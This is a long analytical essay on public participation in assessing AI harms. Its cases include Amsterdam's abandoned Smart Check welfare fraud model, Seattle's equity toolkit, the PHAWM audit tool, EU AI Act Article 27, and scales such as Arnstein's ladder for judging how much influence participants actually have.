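The city presented the plan in late 2021 to its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council argued that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, that the city would process a great deal of personal data to find few irregularities, and that the public had too little insight into such systems or control over them.

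The developers accepted the details of this advice but not its main point. They removed age and some other variables, and carried on. The council ended its involvement after six months, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by journalists from *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, republished by the Pulitzer Center. The project's later manager, Paul de Koning, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea.

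The city then chose a numerical test of fairness, a step most workshops never reach. The table shows figures from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
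| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by that measure, but unfair to Dutch applicants by the measure in the third row, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city's choice is easy to defend, since the measure it chose counts the people who suffer the harm.

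The developers adjusted the weight of past cases in the training data until Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags. But this widened a gap for full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city had not noticed because its analysis did not consider whether applicants had children. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s. Someone with her experience might well have suggested testing for parents, but by then the council had withdrawn.

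In the spring and summer of 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that it increased the number of investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project that November, and the city council agreed the following April. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

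The published accounts of the pilot disagree. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' version is more convincing because they explain their measures and publish group-by-group results that the city calculated for them. They acknowledge that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures.

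Members of the public who look up the model may still get the wrong impression. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use, but it still contains the claims that the model judges applications better than staff and treats almost all groups more equally. It does not include the pilot's results.

The removal of age from the model can be traced to the Participation Council's advice. The council was also right about the danger, but its warning alone did not persuade the city to end the project. The city decided to stop 20 months after that advice, when the pilot had produced worrying results and an outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, had also recommended ending it. Groot Wassink explained that he would have found a biased pilot very difficult to justify.

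Stopping the model did not make the welfare system fair. Caseworkers took over again, and the city's own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process was discriminatory. The city promised a report on human bias but postponed it several times.

### A toolkit for campaigners in Seattle

The organisers of a project in Seattle gave its results to campaigners rather than to the people who ran the systems. Under a 2017 ordinance, the city has to list its surveillance technologies and publish impact reports on them, with input from community representatives. City staff did not think any of these technologies were algorithmic, although several used machine learning to interpret images, such as those of number plates or faces. They therefore overlooked risks that came from the algorithms.

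*An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers set out to design a guide for government employees. A civil rights organisation that worked with them encouraged them to design it for community organisers instead, and they agreed. This is the clearest example of participants changing the project.

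The toolkit has a flowchart for recognising automated systems, a list of questions to ask about them, and an interactive demonstration of how face recognition goes wrong. The questions cover the harm a system does both when it fails and when it works. For example, a camera that misidentifies someone may lead to a wrongful arrest, while a perfectly accurate one could let the police identify everyone at a protest. The team revised the toolkit repeatedly because data scientists wanted precise descriptions of the technology, but community participants found the technical language overwhelming.

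The eScience Institute at the University of Washington records that ACLU Washington, a civil rights organisation, published the toolkit in June 2020. Katell and colleagues wrote their account before that, so it cannot show whether activists' questions changed anything the city bought or used. Researchers could check this by comparing the toolkit's questions with public comments on the city's impact reports, and then with the city's decisions. Katell (2020), in *Toward situated interventions for algorithmic equity*, concludes that community organisations gained most from materials written for their local situation. This supports publishing local versions of the toolkit, though they would be harder to reuse elsewhere.

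### What prevents teams from acting

Even teams that want to act on a workshop's results may find it difficult. In a 2020 study, Michael Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 people who worked on AI products. Fairness work often depended on individual enthusiasts and improvised processes. A checklist could give those enthusiasts a formal process to point to, but participants worried that colleagues would treat it as a box-ticking exercise.

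Sanna Ali and colleagues studied technology workers responsible for AI ethics in 2023 and found that better processes were not enough. Product launches took priority, ethical goals were hard to express in the metrics that companies rewarded, and frequent reorganisations broke up useful working relationships. If a reorganisation moves the named owner of a requirement to another team, the requirement may be forgotten unless responsibility for it passes to the next person in the job.

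ECNL and SocietyInside list similar objections from developers. Some expected consultation to take twice as long, or thought that outsiders did not know enough. Another complaint was "I don't know what to do with their input", while outsiders complained that they never found out what happened to their input. A requirement with a test would help with the first of these complaints, and reporting back to outsiders would help with the second. Developers also objected that senior managers do not want the work and that the business model makes changes difficult, and neither measure would help much with those objections. The SEEK interviewees likewise found it hard to defend work that brought in no revenue.

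Companies can also send the wrong people to the consultation. Lindsey Andersen of Business for Social Responsibility, which advises companies, says the staff who lead it are sometimes not part of the product team and lose track of the results. At Discord, ECNL found the product, engineering and policy staff it met enthusiastic, and it had the chief legal officer's support. These are good conditions for making changes, so the lack of a published result is more disappointing.

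A team can complete every item on a checklist before anyone with the authority to cancel the project has considered whether it should exist. Amsterdam's Smart Check team tested for bias and completed assessments of data protection, human rights and other risks, but city councillor Elisabeth IJmker first heard about the project in the month the pilot was due to begin. Pulitzer Center reports that she considered the question of when profiling is justified a political matter, "something you cannot put into a checkbox".

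### Turning concerns into an audit

The British research project PHAWM (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies) has gone furthest in helping people without AI training write the tests themselves. It began in 2024 with £3.5 million in funding and runs until March 2028. One of the systems it studies is SPARRA, which predicts the risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year for about 80 per cent of people in Scotland.

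In *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy*, Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) report on three two-hour workshops about SPARRA. They chose 12 people from 96 applicants, giving priority to marginalised groups, and nine came to the last session. At the first workshop, participants identified whom the system might affect and how. At the second, they rated seven harms for likelihood and impact, then tried to devise measures for the most important. At the third, they sketched software for an audit.

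Participants clearly ranked one harm first: inaccurate scores for patients with poor access to resources could delay a diagnosis. One proposed measure compared these patients' average score with everyone else's and treated equal averages as fair. This is simple to calculate, but it could give the wrong answer. Suppose 200 of 1,000 poorer patients and 100 of 1,000 other patients will need emergency admission. A model that gives both groups an average risk of 15 per cent passes the test, although it predicts 50 admissions too few for the poorer group and 50 too many for the other. An accurate model would give averages of 20 and 10 per cent, and so would fail. Comparing predicted with actual admissions within each group would be closer to what the participants were worried about.

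The participants wanted to use income or employment status to identify patients with few resources, but SPARRA's data include neither. The health service would have to collect this information or find a substitute, such as the poverty level of a patient's neighbourhood. Responsible AI UK's *PHAWM* adds that the detailed dataset is not public, which makes an independent audit even harder. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues found that people could describe harms fairly easily, though not very precisely, but needed a lot of time and help to devise measures.

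In *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson drop the word "harm" as too subjective. They use "event" for anything an AI application causes that may affect someone, for better or worse, and attach a measure to each event. But "event" doesn't convey the seriousness of something like a missed diagnosis. The researchers gathered user stories at workshops and used them to refine a flowchart that guides people through an audit.

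The project released a free tool in February 2026. According to the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026), an audit has four stages:

1. The organisation describes its AI system in ordinary language.
2. It invites people who use the system or whom its decisions affect.
3. Participants identify possible good and bad effects, choose measures and set criteria, and the system passes or fails on each person's criteria.
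4. The organisation collects the results and can use them to draw up an action plan.

This project covers the steps from concern to test better than any of the others. A patient who sets a strict limit on missed diagnoses can fail a system that a hospital manager would pass, which makes their disagreement visible. But the organisation that started the audit still decides what to do about it. An action plan is optional, so a failed test may not lead to an owner, a deadline or a report back.

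There is little evidence so far of what happens after an audit. The university names Public Health Scotland, the National Library of Scotland and Wikimedia among the project's partners, but it does not name an organisation that has changed an AI system because of an audit. When the tool was released, the team was still refining it and preparing training and support for certification. A useful first case study would follow one failed criterion through to a change in the system and a second test.

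### What laws and standards require

The law could force organisations to take some of these steps. Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires certain organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system may affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, the possible harms, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

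A city that used a model like Smart Check would very probably have to carry out this assessment, but a private employer that screens job applicants generally would not. Employers must still inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, a separate duty that recalls the Norwegian data agreement of 1975.

Article 27 does not require anyone to consult affected people. The Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but create no duties, suggest involving representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil-society organisations where appropriate. Amsterdam had already consulted such a group about Smart Check and gone ahead against its advice, so that suggestion would probably have made little difference. Article 27 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for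 high-risk uses such as welfare and credit until December 2027 at the latest.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, gives consultation a larger role in HUDERIA, its method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. One of the method's four parts covers engaging stakeholders. The others cover the system's context, its risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them. The Council adopted HUDERIA in November 2024. Governments and companies can follow its guidance but are not legally required to.

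ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, is also voluntary. It guides organisations through assessing and documenting an AI system's effects on individuals and society. A company could use it to decide where to record a workshop's findings. Unlike ISO 42001, which SEEK adopted, it is not a certification standard.

Organisations that want more practical help can use the method for community-based impact assessments from the *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* at Data & Society, a US research institute. The institute developed the method through pilots, which it says exposed flawed assumptions and helped to anticipate failures.

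A customer can also require consultation in a contract. Amsterdam's public tender for the scan bikes required AI suppliers to help residents and other stakeholders give input. A customer could go further and withhold the final payment until the supplier has passed the agreed tests and reported the results to the participants.

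## How much influence do participants have over the system?

Participants' influence depends on which decisions are open to them and who makes the final choice. A project leader can respond to every recommendation and still reject them all. Scales for comparing projects on these points predate AI workshops, and the best known comes from American city planning.

### From consultation to ownership

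In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) used a ladder of eight rungs to grade how US officials involved poor residents in urban renewal, anti-poverty work and Model Cities, a neighbourhood programme she had advised on. The table applies the rungs to an imaginary job site.

| Rung | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Job seekers run the service themselves |
| 7. Delegated power | Job seekers hold most of the seats on the board that approves the software |
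| 6. Partnership | The company and job seekers negotiate changes |
| 5. Placation | A few job seekers join an advisory board, and the company decides which advice to take |
| 4. Consultation | Job seekers attend a workshop, and the company promises nothing about the results |
| 3. Informing | The company explains the software but gives people no way to respond |
| 2. Therapy | Applicants who complain get a course in self-confidence, and nobody examines the software |
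| 1. Manipulation | Job seekers sit on a panel that exists to endorse the software |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder non-participation, rungs 3 to 5 tokenism and the top three citizen power. Consultation counts as tokenism when officials offer nothing more, because they remain free to ignore what they hear. By this standard, most workshops on AI harms are tokenistic, even the well-run ones. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which could only advise on the city's welfare model, would be on the placation rung. Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder was a simplification, since real programmes might need 150 rungs and residents disagree among themselves, as do officials.

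Delgado and colleagues designed a four-level scale for participation in AI projects, ranging from "consult" to "own". A project gets a separate grade on each of four questions.

| | Consult | Include | Collaborate | Own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why involve people? | To improve the user's experience | To match the system to people's values | To deliberate about its features | To shape its scope and purpose |
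| What is on the table? | The user interface | The data | The overall design, including the task | Whether and why to build it |
| Who takes part? | People the team recruits for feedback | People the team recruits for their expertise | People the community chooses, for the design | People the community chooses, throughout the project |
| In what form? | Questionnaires and interviews | Group discussions | Continuing joint design and decisions | Participants help decide how to participate |

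A project can fall in different columns on different rows. SEEK's employees discussed training data and prompts as a group, so their workshop would mostly fall under "include". Nobody invited job seekers to that workshop, so they have no place on the scale.

Wilson, Howcroft and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory Design for Positive Impact*, found a similar complication when they graded three of their own language projects. In one, staff of Scotland's careers service defined the task of a chatbot for young people. The researchers graded this as "own", but noted that the chatbot's potential users did not share this ownership. A high grade is therefore not very informative without the name of the group that holds the power.

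Delgado and colleagues do not think every project should aim for ownership. A patient may be happy to comment on an app's wording without wanting to manage its development.

### What 80 projects offered their participants

Delgado and colleagues applied their scale to 80 research papers on participatory methods for designing AI, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. Most of the projects only consulted people. All 80 let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them advise on the model itself, such as which features it used or the threshold for a decision. Eight projects involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose.

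Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the projects. Only 18 papers described meeting the same people more than once, and only three projects involved community members from beginning to end.

The interviewees often wanted to give participants more influence, but said that short timetables, funding that ran out and managers who set other targets held them back. Some teams also left the conversations to user research specialists, which kept participants away from the people who built the model. One technical interviewee said of the participants, "I hardly got to talk to them at all."

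Ordinary AI projects probably give participants less influence than the projects in these published papers, because these researchers had at least set out to involve people. Mushkani's later collection is more encouraging in that people helped to formulate the problem in most of its projects, but it records the stage at which they took part, not their power over the outcome. Someone who answers one questionnaire about a city's plans counts as having helped to formulate the problem, even if the city ignores the answers.

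### Approval for decisions already made

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make its plans look legitimate. It gives the example of cities that require a workshop before they grant planning permission. The developer holds the workshop to get the permit, and the experts may disregard what participants say.

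Arnstein describes how this can happen even when residents raise the right objection. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, officials proposed six small playgrounds for a neighbourhood that was half Black and half white, with four of them in the white district. When Black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical explanation about land and costs. Most of the residents did not understand it, but they endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that there was enough money for a fairer plan. An engineer could win approval in much the same way by answering a question about unequal error rates with a lecture on optimisation.

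Consultation can also change a plan. In Denver, professional planners assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that these shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The two sides agreed to replace the education programme with new credit institutions. The planners kept their formal power, so participants on a low rung of the ladder can still have influence.

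Some researchers told Delgado and colleagues that even a two-hour session is better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because a token session can replace a more serious one or strengthen the existing balance of power. Both views can be right, depending on when the session takes place. The Denver residents spoke while the planners could still change their plans. If a company has already announced a launch date, a workshop may improve the instructions for users, but the company should not cite it as evidence that people wanted the product.

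### When refusal is not on the agenda

None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI. This is partly because Delgado and colleagues included only papers about the design of an AI system, and a project whose participants rejected AI at the first meeting would probably not have produced such a paper.

The interviews that Delgado and colleagues report in their earlier paper are better evidence. Several interviewees in the public sector were working under laws that required AI tools for assessing risk, so they could ask people how to use such a tool but not whether to use it.

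A limited agenda also affects what people ask for. According to Arnstein, survey after survey found that poor mothers most wanted playgrounds for small children. Most had answered without knowing their options, and assumed they might get something if they asked for something small. She thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was possible. Similarly, job seekers who hear only about ways to improve a ranking tool will probably suggest improvements, and the organisers may conclude that nobody objects to the ranking.

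Organisers can reply that they have no authority to cancel the project, which is often true. Arguably, 12 workshop participants should not be able to overturn an elected council's decision. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) argues that participation organised by private bodies cannot replace democratic politics, especially on matters like law enforcement. By the same reasoning, organisers cannot treat participants' approval of a policing system as the public's consent.

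Organisers can still ask participants whether AI is needed, and pass the answer to whoever has the authority to decide. *When no one shows up (at first)* (Munarini, 2025) describes a series of workshops on hiring software that included a "Question Zero" about whether AI was necessary at all. Participants could attach their proposals to that question as well as to later stages, such as shortlisting. The hiring system was fictional, so there was no project to stop, but an organiser could ask the same question about a real one.

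### Unpaid and underpaid work

When Sloane and colleagues describe participation as work, they mainly mean producing and labelling data, which people often do without knowing it. A website visitor who picks out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs to prove they are human may also be labelling images for a company. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, offer an alternative and pay those who agree. Birhane and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million pictures that helped launch modern image recognition. More than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries checked the pictures. Published research often leaves out such workers, and the usual protections for research participants often do not cover them.

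A workshop takes far less of a person's time, but people were complaining about unpaid work long before AI. Some of the residents Arnstein wrote about were so tired of surveys that they demanded a fee for interviews. One woman pointed out that the interviewer earned $3 an hour while her own washing went undone. Neither the participants in Munarini's workshops nor the youth association that helped to organise the workshops received any money.

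Paying participants is the obvious remedy, and it need not be expensive. Paying twelve people £25 an hour for three hours would cost £900. But fees may not be enough for people with children or a long journey. A participant in one of the Montréal workshops behind *Co-Producing AI* thought monthly meetings were sustainable only if the budget covered childcare and travel.

Paying participants does not give them influence, and volunteers can have a great deal of control. Birhane and colleagues describe Masakhane, an online community in which more than 400 people from over 20 countries worked on machine translation for African languages. Participants voted on meeting agendas, moved freely between roles and produced tests of translation from English into 39 languages. Companies with more computing power could still turn the openly shared results into products and keep the profits. A licence that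 gave the community a share of the income might prevent this, but a fee for attending meetings would not.

### Why general-purpose models are harder

Workshops suit a system whose purpose and affected people are known. A hospital can invite its own patients to discuss software that writes up their appointments. The company that built the underlying language model cannot invite everyone affected, because customers will also use the model to write school reports, screen tenants and draft code.

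*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the main ways developers had sought outside views on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other organisations adapt to their own tasks. It found that people could usually influence the model's behaviour but had no say in whether to release it or what it was for. The paper calls this limit the "participatory ceiling".

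The AI company Anthropic asked about 1,000 US adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. It trained a model on the principles that attracted wide agreement and left out more divisive ones, such as those about whether to put individual or collective good first. This is a practical way to produce a list, but it excludes the disagreements that people most need a fair way to settle.

Suresh and colleagues give two reasons for the ceiling. The companies that control these models have little incentive to share decisions with the public, and the questions are too abstract. A teacher can discuss the risks of a particular tutoring program in their classroom, but would find it much harder to say whether being respectful or conveying clear intentions should matter more in a model for everybody. Public ownership would not solve this second problem, because a government building such a model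 would have to ask equally general questions.

They propose moving most participation to two further layers. The middle layer, or "subfloor", serves one field, such as healthcare, and a non-profit, union or local government could run it. The "surface" is a single application in one place. In their medical example, patient groups pool recordings of different accents and dialects, use them to improve a shared transcription model, and list the errors that matter most to their members. Each clinic then discusses with its patients whether to use the tool at all. Clinics don't have to repeat the basic tests, and patients have a realistic chance to refuse the tool.

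The example is hypothetical, and the adapted model would still inherit faults from the model it is built on. If the original developer changed or withdrew its model, the patient groups might have to start again. Suresh and colleagues want developers to respond to demands from the other layers, but do not show how patient groups could force them to. Their journalism example is more promising here because news organisations and writers who claim copyright together have more bargaining power than one writer with a lawyer.

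Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, tried something similar with a real model, working with 30 community organisations in Montréal for two years to adapt an image generator to local ideas of a good public space. They reduced 634 concepts to six criteria and collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. In a later test, residents preferred the adapted model in 700 judgements and the original in 300, but were neutral in the other 1,100, more than half the total. Mushkani recommends treating the neutral answers as a matter for public discussion, not as errors to train away.

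*Participation versus scale* (Young, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024) observes that academics, civil-society groups and regulators are calling for affected communities to have a central role in AI. Organisations may therefore feel pressure to hold workshops even when a system is too general for them to be suitable. In *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People*, Young accepts that local input is in deep tension with building a single system for everyone, but thinks developers could resolve this by starting from problems that communities have identified. This is good advice for new applications, but less help to people whose employer or council has already bought a general-purpose model.

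### When few people turn up

Even a well-planned workshop can fail to attract participants. Munarini invited people aged roughly 18 to 35 who were not AI experts and belonged to groups that might face discrimination in hiring. Ten registered, but only one person was in the room when the session was due to start. Munarini waited, and three more arrived over the next 40 minutes, two of whom had not registered. So it seems only two of the original ten came.

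Munarini did not collect names or email addresses, to make the event safer for people worried about their privacy, but this made it impossible to send reminders. Calendar files or anonymous confirmations might have helped without identifying anyone. The workshop was also not part of a larger event, unlike Munarini's other sessions, which drew 14 and 11 people.

The four participants had one long conversation instead of splitting into groups, and Munarini found it richer than expected. One participant volunteered to help run the next session, which gave that person more influence than most workshop participants get. Four people can explain their experiences well, but a ranking of harms based on their votes would mean very little. Birhane and colleagues count deliberate abstention as a form of participation, but an organiser can't tell whether the people who stayed away did so deliberately.

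Most published projects report less about recruitment than Munarini does. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined 37 AI projects and found that many details of recruitment were missing. The projects tended to recruit people who would use the system or label its data. Some left out people less directly connected to it, such as the patients in a project on software for healthcare workers. Kim and colleagues also cite interviews by Kallina and Singh (2024), in which 70 per cent of the AI practitioners thought their samples had not been inclusive enough.

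### Inside commercial laboratories

Companies build most of the systems people use, but little is known about how they involve the public. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people from commercial AI laboratories and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They concluded that public participation at these companies gave people no decision-making power and had little lasting effect.

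The interviewees most often mentioned consulting outsiders about a product, usually specialists rather than members of the public. Nobody was clearly responsible for participation, and staff who organised it got little recognition. Generous funding also created pressure to produce the results the company wanted. One interviewee had been told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

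The interviews also support focusing on particular products. One interviewee found that people gave much clearer feedback when a product team had definite goals for the conversation. Another recalled an unfocused public discussion of AI models in general, which the company did not find useful.

Nine practitioners cannot represent the whole industry, and the interviews took place around the time ChatGPT was released. But most of the practitioners were interviewed because they already knew about public participation, so they were probably among the most likely to have seen it work. The review by Suresh and colleagues a year later covered newer projects by OpenAI and Anthropic and also found that developers kept control of the important decisions.

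### Making influence checkable

Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company ignored good advice or rejected bad advice. Three commitments would make this easier to judge.

Organisers can publish, before anyone attends, which decisions are open and who will make them. Delgado and colleagues recommend settling these points for each project instead of promising participation in general. A company that has already decided to launch can say that it wants advice only on wording and complaints. Some people will then choose not to attend, but those who do will know what they are agreeing to.

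The second is a published response to each recommendation, which Discord's consultation on harassment lacked. It would give the decision, the reason and the name of whoever decided. Amsterdam's scan-bike team came close with its record of residents' concerns and the replies to them. Readers need to see the whole list rather than a count, because a company could adopt 18 of 20 recommendations and refuse the only two that would cost it money. Companies may be reluctant to publish such a list. Some of the practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed worried about their employer's reputation, and one thought that publishing details of the methods could give away intellectual property.

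The third commitment is a right to stop the project. *Co-Producing AI* proposes that communities should have a veto at several points in a system's life. The rules would need to specify in advance whose objection counts and on what grounds, because groups may disagree. Suppose deaf residents ask a council for software to caption its meetings, while a privacy group objects to the recording of people's voices. Whichever group has the veto would get its way. Mushkani proposes a milder version for AI in public spaces, in which systems are periodically recommissioned. If approval lapsed every two years, for example, a city would have to make the case for its system again, and residents would know when to object.

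Māori speakers in New Zealand have had something close to a veto. In 2018 they recorded and labelled 300 hours of speech in their language in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. Birhane and colleagues report that the community kept the recordings from companies and drew up rules to retain control of its data. It insists that Māori people build any technology made from the recordings and benefit directly from it. The refusal worked because the community had something companies wanted. Job applicants are rarely in that position, since an applicant who withholds a résumé loses the chance of a job. They would need a union, a contract or a law to give their refusal the same force.
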